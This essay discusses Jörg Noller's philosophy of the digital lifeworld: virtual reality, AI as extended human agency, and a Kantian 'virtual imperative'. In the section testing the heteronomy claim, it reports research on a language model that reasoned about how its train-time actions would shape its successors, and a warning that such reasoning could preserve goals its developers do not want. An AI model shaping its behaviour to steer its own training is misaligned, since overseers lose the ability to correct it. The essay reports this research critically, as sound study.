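# Jörg Noller's "Digitalität: Zur Philosophie der digitalen Lebenswelt"

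## What is digitality, and why does Noller call it a lifeworld and not a tool?

*Digitalität: Zur Philosophie der digitalen Lebenswelt* ("Digitality: On the Philosophy of the Digital Lifeworld") is a 123-page essay by the German philosopher Jörg Noller. The Swiss publisher Schwabe released it on 11 June 2022 as volume 75 of its series *reflexe*. Noller came to the subject from Kant. He wrote his doctorate on the problem of freedom after Kant and his habilitation, the second thesis expected of future professors in Germany, on personal forms of life. When the book appeared, he was temporarily filling a chair of practical philosophy at Konstanz. He has since published a handbook of the field with Karoline Reinhardt, which the University of Passau announced under the heading *Philosophie der Digitalität*.

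According to the publisher's summary of Noller (2022), *Digitalität*, the digital lifeworld has outgrown the philosophy of technology and the philosophy of media, and philosophers should treat it as "a new ontological structure", a new way in which things exist. In the first two chapters, Noller asks what digitality and virtuality are. He then devotes three chapters to the "categories" of digitality: ubipresence (access from anywhere at any time), interobjectivity (the interweaving of human and machine performances) and transsubjectivity (the blurring of the line between makers and receivers of information). The rest of the book covers ethics, aesthetics, education and enlightenment, with a few closing pages on anthropology. Christian Zolles (2022), in *Rezension*, and Gregor Bös, in a review headed *Jörg Noller*, reconstruct the argument with page references.

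### Digitization and digitality

"Digitality" is a less common word than "digitization", and it came into use through Felix Stalder, a Swiss cultural theorist who published *Kultur der Digitalität* in 2016. Stalder explained the difference in an interview at a 2019 conference in Munich, printed in *Was ist Digitalität?* (2021), which Hauck-Thum and Noller edited. Digitization in the narrow sense turns an analogue medium into a digital one, as when someone scans a book to make an electronic copy. In a wider sense, it means reorganising whatever people used to organise with analogue media. Stalder compares this with literacy, which in the narrow sense means that individuals learn to read and write, and in the wide sense means that a whole society starts to run its affairs on writing where it once relied on speech.

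Stalder uses "digitality" for what arises when digitization has gone deep and wide enough to open a new space of possibilities. Digitality is related to digitization as book culture is to literacy. Beyond a population able to read, book culture brought linear argument, causes that come before their effects, and a canon in which each piece of knowledge had its place. With digitality come associative links, simultaneity, and feedback in which cause and effect run together. Stalder dates the change to around 2000 and declines to call it good or bad.

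He also names three patterns by which people now arrive at shared meanings, which is what he takes culture to be. In referentiality, people pick items out of an enormous stock of existing pictures, videos and texts and pass them on. In communality, friends and followers confirm the choice and add to it. In algorithmicity, software has already cut the stock down to a size people can take in, as when a search engine reduces a hundred million links to ten per page.

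All of this concerns how people make sense of things. Noller keeps the distinction and adds a claim about what exists. In their introduction to the same volume, Hauck-Thum and Noller write that digitality constitutes "a reality of its own kind", which interferes with, complements and extends the reality people already have. Noller had already held in the abstract of *Interobjektivität*, a talk for the 2019 conference, that digital objects and processes exist in a different way from analogue things. He makes the same claim on page 21 of the book, in a passage that Zolles quotes. He writes there that the issue is no longer only changed understandings of reality "but changed realities", and that virtual reality is a reality in its own right.

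Noller needs his own argument, because he could be wrong even if Stalder is right about everything. New habits of attention do not by themselves add anything to what exists, any more than the rise of the novel did.

Noller also needs a definition of digitality, and even close collaborators disagree with him about it. In a conversation recorded in May 2023 and published as Geiger, Gramelsberger and colleagues' *Philosophical digitality research*, the philosopher of science Gabriele Gramelsberger reserves "digital" for what computers control. Sybille Krämer, a philosopher known for work on media, applies it to any continuum that people have broken into units they can recombine, which includes the alphabet. (On that usage, book culture was an early digital culture, which makes Stalder's comparison closer than he may have meant it to be.) Noller places himself between them. He starts from the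 use of digital media in everyday practice and uses "digitization" for the machinery. This lets him avoid arguing about binary code, but his definition then depends mostly on what "everyday practice" means.

### The analogy with life

The argument begins with Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who held that a medium reshapes human affairs whatever messages it carries. People attend to the message and overlook the medium. According to Bös (page 9 of the book), Noller extends this point by arguing that users of digital media have become blind to both the medium and the layer of reality it sustains.

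For Noller, digitality is a layer that emerges from its technology as life emerges from physical and chemical processes (p. 22). Someone could list every chemical reaction inside a rabbit without learning that the rabbit is hiding from a fox. Similarly, someone could record every voltage in a bank's servers without learning that a tenant has paid the rent. Yet the payment has effects, such as the landlord no longer sending reminders, which the voltages do little to explain. Since objects of digitality have effects that a technical description misses, Noller concludes that philosophy needs separate categories for them, much as biologists use concepts such as organism and species that chemists don't need.

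Bös finds this interesting and asks how it would deal with causal exclusion, a standard difficulty for anyone who says that higher-level things have effects of their own. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, then the voltages in one server are enough to produce the voltages in the next, and so on up to the ink on the landlord's bank statement. The payment then seems to cause nothing, unless it just is the voltages, in which case it is nothing over and above the technology. Bös thinks the book offers a conceptual proposal here without a technical treatment, which he attributes to its intended audience.

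The gap matters more than that excuse suggests, because the analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the one Noller wants. If "irreducible" means that the vocabulary of chemistry can't express what biologists want to explain, few people would object, and this is enough to justify separate categories. But most biologists would disagree if it means that organisms bring about things which their chemistry does not, since biology abandoned the idea of vital forces long ago. The phrase "a reality in its own right" is closer to this stronger meaning.

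A later article offers better material. In *Virtuelle Realität*, Noller (2023) analyses banknotes using the American philosopher Lynne Baker's "constitution view", on which one thing can make up another without being identical with it. A block of marble constitutes a statue in a world where people make and recognise statues. Likewise, a sheet of printed paper constitutes a banknote, given a central bank and a public that accepts its notes. The banknote can then do things that paper as such cannot, because the institutions around the paper are part of what makes it a banknote. This probably does not defeat the exclusion argument, because institutions also consist of people and things with physical causes. But anyone who takes the argument this far must also apply it to marriages, laws and universities. Digital objects would then be no less real than those, which may be enough for Noller's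 purposes.

### Money and virtualization

Money is also the book's main example of virtualization, the process by which a practice becomes functionally independent of the material it first depended on. When people pay with coins and banknotes, a physical object changes hands. Digital banking removes the need for that object, but money keeps its economic role, and people still price goods, pay wages and settle debts. Bös reports that Noller infers from this that one can study virtual reality in general without studying the technology that happens to realise it, because the role is what matters.

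Bös is surprised that Noller doesn't mention functionalism in the philosophy of mind, where philosophers have argued over the same move for decades. Functionalists hold that pain, for instance, is whatever state is caused by injury and causes avoidance. Neurons play this role in humans, but something else might play it in another creature. Critics ask whether a state could play the role without being pain. Similarly, one can ask what board-game money lacks, since it circulates among the players just as currency does.

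Noller gives a partial answer in a later paper, *Against virtual inflationism*, where he calls his account "functionalist". By function he means something defined by purposes and rules, not merely a pattern of causes and effects, which is the usual sense in the philosophy of mind. He argues against the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that virtual objects are structures of digital information and that things in a simulation are real. Noller objects that this expands the virtual to include every mountain and wall that a computer can copy. He would include only what is social or inherently follows rules. Chalmers had offered a virtual calculator as an example that involves no social institution, and Noller replies that a calculator still follows the rules of arithmetic, whether or not humans invented them. He therefore counts a chess game on a screen as chess, but a mountain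 on a screen as only a simulated mountain. He also argues that Chalmers can account for a player's ability to pick up a virtual treasure but not for why it is worth anything, because structure cannot explain value.

This suits money well, and it deals with the board game, whose rules confine the notes to the board. It gives less support to the idea that money *became* virtual. Three years before the book, Simon Küffer argued against the familiar story of money's progressive dematerialisation in *Das massenmediale Bild als konstitutives Moment des Geldes*. Mesopotamian temples recorded credit on clay tablets long before anyone struck a coin. England under Henry II used notched sticks. On the Pacific island of Yap, a stone the size of a house counted as money while it lay on the sea floor. For Küffer, money is a meaning that people produce by accepting it because others do, and it makes little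 sense to say that something became virtual if it always was. To show how little the material matters, he points out that cash at home is safer in a crisis than money in an account because the state vouches only for the cash.

Noller nearly concedes the point in his later work. He now counts paper banknotes as virtual objects that are not digital, and in the 2023 article he says that virtual reality has always been part of human life. This strengthens the claim that virtual things are real, since hardly anyone doubts that banknotes are real, but it also makes what is new harder to identify. If virtual reality is as old as credit, digital banking did not create a layer of reality, and any novelty presumably comes from the changed relations that the three categories describe.

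Krämer objects to the word "independent". In the conversation with Geiger and colleagues, she points to the resources that computing, including AI, consumes, and suspects a "myth of disembodiment" in talk of the virtual. She says that anyone who wants to speak or write in public now depends on "the umbilical cord of electricity". Noller agrees, but sees no conflict with his view. A banknote is a material object, and its virtual value is still real. Virtual reality likewise emerges on a material basis, given the right context and configuration.

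The reply works as a point about what exists, since functional independence means that money can change its carrier, though it still needs one. But the banknote is a convenient example. It can lie in a drawer for ten years without upkeep and still work during a power cut, whereas a digital balance needs running machines whenever somebody wants to use it. Krämer complained that people forget this, and a philosophy that sets the technology aside on principle gives them little reason to remember. Gramelsberger, who offers to mediate, ends up closer to Krämer. She describes computers as devices that turn energy into symbols and expects their consumption of resources to grow enormously.

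### Simulation, illusion and fiction

Noller uses "virtual reality" for any digitally sustained reality that has effects of its own, such as the internet and digital money. According to Zolles, Noller recalls that the Latin *virtus* means "force", so the virtual is something that acts on the world. The term usually suggests a headset, a habit Noller traces to the American philosopher Michael Heim, whose books of the 1990s helped make it nearly synonymous with immersion, illusion, simulation or fiction.

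Simulation is the easiest to separate from virtual reality. As Bös summarises page 32, a simulation represents some independent part of reality and has its effects only as a representation. A weather model changes what people do because they take it to represent tomorrow's weather, whereas a bank transfer is itself the payment rather than a representation of one made elsewhere. Virtual reality also differs from illusion. A perfect illusion would be as convincing as any immersive scene, so immersion cannot be what makes something a virtual reality.

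Fiction is harder to distinguish from virtual reality. According to Bös, Noller relies on virtual reality's effects on the analogue world to tell them apart, but Bös objects that fiction has such effects too, as when fans organise conventions. Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the story of a young man's hopeless love, moved some readers to harm themselves, so it would count as a virtual reality if such effects were enough.

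Bös finds a solution in the book's remarks on computer games. On page 42, Noller classes single-player games as fictions or simulations, and holds that games become virtual reality when they connect several players who interact. The criterion then seems to be that a virtual reality must let agents interact, as well as have effects. This has some merit, since a player can wrong another player by breaking a promise but cannot wrong a character run by the computer. It would also exclude *Werther*, whose many readers did not interact inside the novel.

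The repair is hard to reconcile with the later paper. If rules make the difference, chess against a computer qualifies as virtual even with only one human player, and a single-player game should not count as mere fiction just because it is solitary. Noller might say that chess is a special case because it was a practice before it moved onto the computer, whereas most single-player games tell a story, but that would add a third criterion.

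Uwe Voigt distinguishes fictional from virtual objects differently in *Schattenspiele* (2023), using Sherlock Holmes as a test case. He counts the Holmes of the printed stories as fictional and, with some hesitation, the Holmes of a film too. A Holmes whom somebody plays on a computer at home is, for Voigt, an exemplary virtual object, and so is one who walks beside a player wearing a headset. A pattern of coloured dots that happened to look like Holmes would not count, because nobody intended it. Voigt's reason is that a fictional object affects the world only through some individual who refers to it, while a virtual object acts on people's senses through a physical device and can often change in response to what they do. This handles *Werther* better than Noller's appeal to effects, since Werther himself never acted on anyone.

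Voigt places virtual objects inside a fictional frame, a shared "as if" that includes the user, which is a strange way to describe a bank transfer. His account fits games and Noller's fits money, but neither seems to fit both well, so "virtual" may have two different meanings here.

### What "lifeworld" adds

The word "Lebenswelt" (lifeworld) in Noller's subtitle comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. Schnell and Dunger recount in *Digitalisierung der Lebenswelt* that in the 1930s Husserl diagnosed a crisis of the European sciences and blamed the sciences themselves, insofar as they saw establishing objective facts as their main task. He contrasted this view of science with the lifeworld, the everyday world that people take for granted before they do any science.

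Noller needs the term to separate his view from the idea that digital technology is a set of instruments. Bös, reviewing the book for a phenomenological readership, complains that it never specifies the term. Noller sometimes claims priority for a phenomenological description of digitality, but he does not place his approach among the phenomenologists or draw on their long debate about technology.

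Two years later, Noller (2024) supplied the missing explanation in *Extended human agency*, quoting Husserl's remark in *Crisis of European Sciences* that the lifeworld "is given prior to all ends". A tool serves an end that somebody already has. People can only come to have ends because they already live in a lifeworld, so whatever belongs to it cannot be merely one more means. Noller maintains that AI and other digital technology belong to it, and he cites the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who coined the word "onlife" for the merging of online and offline existence.

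Then, in the same paper, he says he is going beyond Husserl and reads "lifeworld" as everyday practice, meaning a context of patterns (economic, emotional, visual, linguistic and so on) together with purposes that people need to realise. His examples are translating a text, making a picture on command and detecting a disease from an image. This answers Bös in that the term now has a definition and a source. But it loses part of the support Husserl was meant to provide. A lifeworld that comes before all ends excludes the tool view by definition, while one made up of everyday purposes can easily include tools. Hammers belong to everyday practice, and all three of Noller's examples seem to involve somebody using a program to get something done.

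The case against calling digitality a tool therefore needs a further argument, which the 2024 paper gives in a remark contrasting AI with glasses. Glasses are an artefact that a person puts on, whereas AI, Noller says, is a structure and process in which people are themselves involved, for instance because the texts they publish online may end up in its training data. People don't become part of a hammer by using it. Language is a better comparison, because people use it for their purposes and it also consists of what they and others have said. Noller does give language a central place as the carrier of human purposes. It is unclear how far this argument extends beyond AI and the internet, for example to a spreadsheet or a digital thermostat.

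Noller also doesn't think this integration happens by itself. In the conclusion, he warns that people still encounter badly integrated AI as a technological object, and that it leaves them dependent on the experts who control it. "Lifeworld" therefore partly describes where digital technology already is and partly prescribes where it ought to be.

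## How does digital mediation change the relation between people, objects and AI?

Noller models digitality on the internet, artificial intelligence and computer games. According to Zolles, who cites pages 24 and 25 of the book, the three are interconnected, and the categories of digitality describe how they have changed the relations between subjects and objects. An online game, for example, combines all three, since it runs over the internet and software controls many of the characters that players meet.

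Noller (2022) makes much of the same argument about AI in English in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity*. The article and the book even share sentences. For example, both include a play on Kant that Bös quotes from page 48 of the book, according to which data without algorithms are blind and algorithms without data are empty.

### The three categories

Noller's categories predate the book. In *Dritte Natur* ("Third Nature"), an abstract for a 2019 conference in Munich, he asked whether digitization creates a third nature beside the physical world and culture. If so, he wrote, philosophers need categories for it, and he named interobjectivity, transsubjectivity and "atopischer Präsentismus" (placeless presentism). By 2022 he had renamed the last one ubipresence. The new name seems better, because "placeless" suggests that a digital object is nowhere, whereas people can reach it from anywhere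 at any time.

When a library has only one copy of a journal, whoever borrows it keeps everyone else from reading it. But a student in Lima and a supervisor in Konstanz can open a shared online document at the same time, and when one of them deletes a paragraph, it disappears for the other too. In response to Noller's remarks on teaching, Bös objects that writing had already freed the giving of reasons from particular times and places. That is true, but no printer can correct every copy of an edition at once. In his other abstract for the conference, Noller wanted to focus on numerical identity, the question of when something counts as one and the same thing. Two printed copies are clearly two objects with the same text, but it would be odd to say that the student and the supervisor have two documents because they are looking at two screens.

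In interobjectivity, neither the human nor the machine is simply the subject or the object. A navigation app, for example, calculates a driver's route partly from the speeds that other drivers' phones report. Her phone reports its speed too, so while she uses the app to get home, her trip helps determine the next driver's route.

Noller took the word "interobjective" from Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology who published *On the Existence of Digital Objects* in 2016, and changed its meaning. By Noller's account, Hui uses it only for technical relations, which he contrasts with the world that people share. When an airline's email puts a flight into a calendar and the calendar sets an alarm, the email, the calendar entry and the alarm stand in interobjective relations in Hui's sense. Noller would include the traveller, whose plan to catch the flight gives these relations their purpose. In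 2019 he had already written that digital objects include the subject who knows and produces them, but he had not yet specified how. In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025), Noller also credits the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who used the concept in 1994 for the part that artefacts play in social life. Latour's use is closer to Noller's, which makes the name less misleading than it looks.

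Transsubjectivity, the blurred line between makers and receivers, is easiest to see in reference works. A buyer who finds a mistake in a printed encyclopedia can at most write to the editors who commissioned the articles, while a reader who finds one in Wikipedia can correct it for the next reader. In his 2024 paper on extended human agency, Noller borrows the word "prosumer" from the American futurist Alvin Toffler, who used it for people who consume what they produce. Digital prosumers consume and produce at once by taking part in the digital lifeworld, but they need not consume their own products.

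Bös points out that even Wikipedia is run by a minority, so authors and readers remain distinct, though any reader can quickly become an author. Noller also uses "transsubjective" in a more ambitious sense, for a context in which interests, aims, knowledge and emotions no longer belong exclusively to one person, because people share them and link them with those of others. Wikipedia is weak evidence for this, since someone can correct the date of a battle without sharing anyone else's feelings about it.

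### Neither a tool nor a person

Noller developed his view of AI partly in response to Catrin Misselhorn, a German philosopher who works on machine ethics. She looks for a middle way between reducing AI to technology and expecting it to duplicate the human mind. She thinks engineers can build machines that make moral decisions in a functional sense, but not machines that fully reproduce consciousness or free will. Noller agrees on the need for a middle way, but he thinks Misselhorn still starts in the wrong place by asking what an individual machine can do.

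Noller argues that the tool view and the person view both place a human on one side and a machine on the other. Intelligence is a technical property of an object that a subject uses if AI is a tool, but belongs to the machine as a subject if AI is a person, which leads people to idolise or fear it. Noller instead starts from the performance. For example, a radiologist might reach a diagnosis with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The hospital acts on one diagnosis, and we can describe how it came about without settling whether the software is an instrument or a colleague.

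Noller calls such joint achievements "augmented intelligence". The idea goes back to the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to raise people's intellectual effectiveness by treating them and their machines as a single system. Noller likes the idea of a single system but thinks Engelbart focused too much on how much more people could achieve and not enough on how the nature of their activity changes.

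If the argument works, the distinction between weak and strong AI also no longer matters. Noller takes weak AI to mean that machines simulate human intelligence and strong AI to mean that they realise it. Both are claims about what the machine has by itself, which he no longer asks about.

Bös calls this reading of the contrast between weak and strong AI idiosyncratic (p. 55 of the book), because he thinks the contrast concerns how widely a system's abilities generalise. Noller has the stronger case. In a note to the 2024 paper, he quotes the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who define weak AI as the hypothesis that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and strong AI as the hypothesis that such machines are actually thinking. Bös's distinction is real, but it is usually called the distinction between narrow and general AI.

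Still, Noller doesn't show that a question has no answer by setting it aside. When two people carry a piano upstairs, they perform one action, but we can still ask whether one of them was only resting his hands on it. Similarly, someone can accept that the diagnosis was a joint achievement and still ask whether anything in the software understands what a tumour is. Noller even offers part of an answer. He says that neural networks began by simulating the brain and then developed their own logic, so that they realise intelligence in their own causal way. This is closer to strong AI than to the view that the question no longer arises. He has also softened his wording, from writing in 2022 that questions about AI's moral status as a subject or agent "no longer arise" once people take it as part of the lifeworld, to writing by 2024 that the question "no longer primarily arises".

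### Judgement and heteronomy

Noller nevertheless asks what kind of judgement AI has, using a distinction from Kant. Determining judgement applies a given rule to a case, as when a customs officer uses a tariff list to decide whether a bicycle trailer counts as a vehicle. Reflecting judgement starts with the case and looks for the rule, as when a doctor tries to work out what unites several patients with unfamiliar symptoms. Noller grants AI a kind of determining judgement but denies it the reflecting kind.

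Noller connects this with heteronomy, Kant's term for being determined by purposes or laws from outside oneself. Programmers and users give AI its goals, and it does not freely choose original ones. He therefore allows that a self-driving car may be "hypothetically autonomous" but not autonomous in the full sense. In the 2024 paper, he defines intelligence as the capacity to realise purposes. It is heteronomous if something else supplied the purpose and autonomous if the intelligent being set the purpose itself.

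Heteronomy doesn't obviously rule out reflecting judgement. A neural network that recognises cats arrives at its rule from examples instead of being given one, which seems closer to the doctor's procedure than the customs officer's. Noller cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner for the view that neural networks abstract patterns from individual data, and adds that people can understand these patterns as concepts. He could reply that engineers decide beforehand what counts as success, whereas for Kant reflecting judgement supplies its own guiding principle. But that reply would reduce the point about judgement to the point about purposes, which depends on whether AI's purposes must always come from elsewhere.

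Noller says on page 58 that neural networks always act heteronomously, but Bös finds little support for this in the book. Noller doesn't say whether the limit is due to law and ethics or to the present state of technology. He seems to mean a limit in principle, and the only backing Bös can find is a polemical 1988 citation of Dreyfus, a philosophical critic of AI. An argument that old could still be right, but a polemical remark is unlikely to cover systems that nobody had built in 1988.

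Bös's other objection seems more damaging. Noller tells his readers to stop treating AI as a subject, but then discusses whether neural networks know or judge anything, which apparently treats them as subjects. The article partly answers this by describing AI as a set of modular functions that do not exist independently of the people who set goals for them. We can say that a function sorts cases without treating it as a subject, just as we say that a calculator adds. The word "outside" is harder to defend. If AI's purposes come from outside it, then a boundary separates AI from its users, and interobjectivity was supposed to make that boundary unimportant.

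### Extended agency and "linguistic enactors"

In later papers, Noller keeps the basic argument and tries to explain more exactly how people and AI are connected. In 2022, he opposed four attitudes: ideologising AI, treating it as a living person, reducing it to a tool and dramatising it as a danger. In 2024, he opposed four accounts of what AI is, adding simulation to the list and dropping the fear of AI. On the simulation account, AI imitates human intelligence. On the instrumentalist account, it is just a tool, and on the anthropomorphic account, it is human-like. On the indifference account, which he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, technological progress will merge AI with human intelligence.

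His alternative is that AI extends human agency. The model is the "extended mind" of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that thinking can reach beyond the head into a person's surroundings. Noller applies this to action and purposes, with language as the carrier. To say what sort of extension he means, he goes through four relations between people and technology that the American philosopher Don Ihde distinguished:

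- In an embodiment relation, people experience the world through the technology, as with glasses.
- In a hermeneutic relation, they have to interpret it, as with the number on a thermometer.
- In an alterity relation, it appears to them as something other than themselves. Ihde put computers here.
- In a background relation, it does its work unnoticed.

Noller thinks that none of these relations fits AI. Embodiment comes closest, but his contrast between AI and glasses rules it out, along with the kind of relation we have to a thermometer. Treating AI as background would underrate its importance, and an alterity relation would conflict with its being part of the lifeworld. He therefore adds an "extension relation", in which people are part of the process they use.

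Noller's objection to classing AI under alterity assumes that AI belongs to the lifeworld in his sense, which a critic who experiences AI as alien will deny. Ihde was also classifying relations, not devices, and a person can have several of these relations with the same chatbot. A tenant may read its summary of her lease much as she would read a gauge, and then argue with it about what the lease allows. Noller comes close to admitting this, since he classes badly integrated AI under alterity or background relations. So the extension relation is probably best treated as a fifth possibility, which only some uses of AI realise.

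In the 2025 paper, Noller discusses large language models and "4E cognition", a family of views on which thinking is embodied, embedded in an environment, enacted through active engagement and extended into tools. Enactive accounts pose a difficulty for him because they tie sense-making to a body that moves and perceives, which a language model lacks. Noller responds by calling the models "linguistic enactors", which take part in human sense-making through dialogue and symbols. Unlike a notebook, they respond to what a person has just written. He concedes that they only partly meet the enactive standard.

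A strict enactivist might not grant even that, since enactivism began as a protest against equating thinking with manipulating symbols. The word "enactor" also sounds like the name of somebody who acts, which brings back Bös's worry. Noller tries to preempt this worry. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and he says that this recombines statistical regularities without pursuing any ends of the model's own. Purposes enter through the model's relation to people, because its output affects which intentions they are likely to form. He compares it to architecture, which makes some actions easy and others hard without having intentions of its own.

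### A worked example: translating a museum label

Noller uses translation as an example. Suppose a curator in Konstanz needs an English version of a label about a woman who fled her village in 1945 and spent her life writing about her *Heimat*. A language model translates the word as "homeland". That sounds too political to the curator, so she asks for alternatives. The model generates "home region", with a note that the German word conveys a feeling of belonging. The curator now sees that she had relied on the word in her German label too, and she rewrites both versions to say that the woman missed the dialect and her mother's shop.

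The model learned its English from the work of countless earlier writers and translators, so the curator is working with their choices, and her label may become training data in turn if the museum puts it online. Her aim also changed along the way, from getting a translation to improving the original. This seems to be what Noller has in mind when he says that language models shape the field of possible intentions. Regarding the model as a tool, like a better dictionary, leaves out these effects. Yet the curator wanted an English label and decided when it was good enough, which we would overlook if we regarded the model as a person and said that it translated the label.

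Noller's account describes this episode better than either rival, but it does not remove the opposition between the curator and the model. If the English label gives the year as 1946, she will want to know whether she mistyped it or the model changed it, because the answer determines what she has to check next time. Noller accepts something similar when he discusses hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that models produce because their design favours plausibility over truth. He concludes that reliable use requires "human–machine co-regulation", and it is hard to see how people could regulate a model without distinguishing its contribution from their own.

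Noller's own practice raises the same difficulty. In the acknowledgements of the 2025 paper, he reports using ChatGPT for "linguistic revision and idea development" and declares that all content, arguments and conclusions are his own. Such statements are now common in academic papers, and he could say that his assigns responsibility for the paper without specifying how it was produced. But if developing ideas with a model is a case of interobjectivity, the arguments may be entirely his only in the sense that he is responsible for them.

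### Testing the heteronomy claim

When Noller calls AI heteronomous, he could mean that its purposes came from outside, or that it cannot adopt or protect a purpose. He argues mainly for the first claim in 2022 and comes closer to the second in 2025, when he says that language models pursue no ends of their own.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. The researchers noticed this while reviewing ordinary behavioural tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test environments in which it occurred did not mention training or future models. Sometimes the model reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour, and it took this into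 account when deciding how to act. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes the model calling resistance to shutdown a pattern that "must NOT be reinforced".

The claim about origin still clearly holds despite this. GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman also guess that its reasoning came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward some outputs over others. If so, both the goals and the tendency to protect them came from outside the model.

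The claim about ability is harder to defend. A system that chooses an action partly because of what training would otherwise do to its successors seems to be protecting a purpose, whoever supplied it. The evidence is limited, because this reasoning appeared only occasionally and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what produced its action. But it is enough to cast doubt on an unqualified "cannot", and Højmark and Newman warn that models could use similar reasoning to preserve goals their developers do not want.

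Noller can't easily dismiss the case by saying that GLM-5.3 merely predicts tokens, because his argument for digitality depends on the idea that a technical description can miss what a digital process does. In the 2025 paper, he also endorses Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's warning against dismissing neural networks as collections of statistical calculations.

Noller could fall back on the claim about where an AI's purposes come from, but that alone doesn't show that the AI lacks autonomy. People get many of their purposes from parents, teachers and advertising, and Kant did not conclude that nobody is autonomous. For Kant, autonomy depends on whether a person can give herself the law she acts on, wherever she first heard of it. Noller would then have to explain what is missing when GLM-5.3 considers, as Højmark and Newman report, what kind of agent it wants to be. A good answer may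 be that the model understands nothing of what it writes, but that would be a claim about what the machine is like by itself, and Noller wanted to leave that question behind.

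## What does the digital lifeworld mean for human freedom and responsibility?

Noller also models his ethics on Kant's. Under Kant's categorical imperative, people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Noller's counterpart is the "virtual imperative", which Zolles quotes from page 69: "Act so that your networking enlarges the virtual space of action."

Bös explains, based on pages 67 and 68, that a virtual space of action is a place where actions happen, such as YouTube, Twitter or the internet as a whole, rather than a set of possible actions. Suppose a mechanic posts a repair guide for a washing machine, and owners in other countries add photographs and corrections. They have presumably enlarged the space, because people can now do something together there that they couldn't do before.

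Despite its name, Noller's rule prescribes a result, whereas Kant's tests the principle behind an action. Anyone who applies Noller's rule therefore has to know what counts as enlargement. Spam adds messages and a new server adds capacity, but neither seems to be what he wants. In the 2023 conversation with Geiger and colleagues, he speaks of expanding "the scope of possibilities". That aim is more plausible, but it brings back the set of possible actions that the book apparently ruled out.

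### Parallel spaces

Noller doesn't mean that more networking is always better, although the rule sounds libertarian in this way when read alone. According to Bös, he holds that the dark web, which people reach with software that hides their identity and location, contradicts the rule because it sets up a "parallel space". He thinks fake-news networks also contradict it, because they have no "coherent connection" to the global internet. That phrase is the only hint of a principle Bös finds in the book, and he objects that it leaves unclear where the rule meets freedom of speech and when contradicting others becomes incoherence.

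If "coherent connection" means a technical link, most fake-news networks have one, since they run on ordinary websites and social media. If it means agreement in content, anyone who disputes a common belief risks being excluded, including people who turn out to be right. A better reading would be that a network is coherently connected when it is open to objections from outside. Noller suggests something like this in the 2023 conversation, saying that virtual space can "collapse", as in filter bubbles, when AI creates spaces that revolve only around ourselves. On this reading, a site that misreports a train crash but prints corrections would belong to the common space, while one that bans everybody who asks for evidence would not.

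This reading works fairly well for fake news but badly for the dark web. The BBC, for example, has published a copy of its news site there for readers whose governments block the ordinary one, and the hidden route is what connects those readers to the global internet. The reading would also imply that a closed support group for people with HIV is wrong, so Noller would still have to say which closures are legitimate.

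Noller's article *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* makes the fake-news case harder. It lists "authoritative claims regarding spreading misinformation" among the ways that misuse of AI infrastructure can restrict virtual spaces of action. The phrase is unclear, but he seems to mean authorities who call something misinformation in order to silence it. If so, an official who acts against a fake-news network may be protecting the space of action by the book's standard but restricting it by the article's.

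### When a platform shuts people out

Bös mentions that Twitter closed its API, the interface through which outside programs read a platform's data. Suppose that, after such a closure, a researcher can no longer track rumours during floods, and an app that reads posts aloud to blind users stops working. The closure clearly violates the virtual imperative, because it reduces both what people can do and how many people can do it. The company might reply that spammers used the same interface and were driving people away. That would be a dispute about facts, and once it was settled, the rule would determine whether the closure was wrong.

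Removing lawful speech is a harder case. Imagine that a few users send rude but lawful messages to a local councillor until she and several others stop posting. Deleting the messages restricts a few people and benefits many, so it seems to be justified under the rule. But the same reasoning would justify deleting the lawful posts of a small religious group that most other users find annoying, so a rule based only on the size of the space is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

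Kant's principle that nobody may treat people merely as means might help. Noller comes close to it in the article on robots, where he says that human–machine interaction should serve human ends and not "instrumentalize or objectify human beings". If he built this into the virtual imperative, the convenience of others could not simply outweigh each person's claim to access. Bös calls the imperative "at least incomplete", and this principle may be what it lacks.

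### Digital enlightenment

In 1784, Kant defined enlightenment as people's exit from their self-incurred immaturity, by which he meant the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. This immaturity is self-incurred when it comes from a lack of courage rather than a lack of understanding. Noller asks how people can leave their "self-incurred digital immaturity" (p. 98). According to Bös, Noller describes immature users as those who treat the internet as a static store of information or a medium of consumption (p. 97), while mature users actively help to enlarge the space of action.

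But people can be active online without thinking for themselves, as when a man forwards forty rumours a day. A pensioner who never posts but compares three newspapers before she votes is using her own understanding. Stader (2024), in *Inversion der Aufklärung. Kants Begriff der Unmündigkeit als sozialphilosophische Kritik*, argues that Kant's contemporaries saw enlightenment as the discovery and spread of true knowledge, while Kant emphasised people's independent use of their faculties. By Kant's standard, someone who contributes only true information may still be immature.

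Noller could defend contribution by appealing to what Kant called the "public use of reason", which is reasoning addressed to the reading public. An army officer, for example, must obey orders on duty but may publish a criticism of them. In the article on robots, Noller hopes that people who share their knowledge, aims and emotions through AI will come to use reason in this way. Public argument needs people who publish, so contributors help maintain the conditions in which others can think for themselves. Contributing is valuable for this reason, even if it does not make every contributor mature.

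The same article explains immaturity more convincingly. Kant called "statutes and formulas" the shackles of a lasting immaturity, and Noller warns against submitting to algorithmic ones that serve, for instance, economic ends. Someone who posts all day because a feed rewards outrage would count as immature despite being active. Stiegler (2018), in *Die Aufklärung in the Age of Philosophical Engineering*, draws a much gloomier conclusion from Kant's idea. He denies that digital society has come of age, partly because the traces people leave online seem to be used mainly to profile their behaviour, which increases their heteronomy. Active users leave more traces than passive ones, so the book's advice could make this worse.

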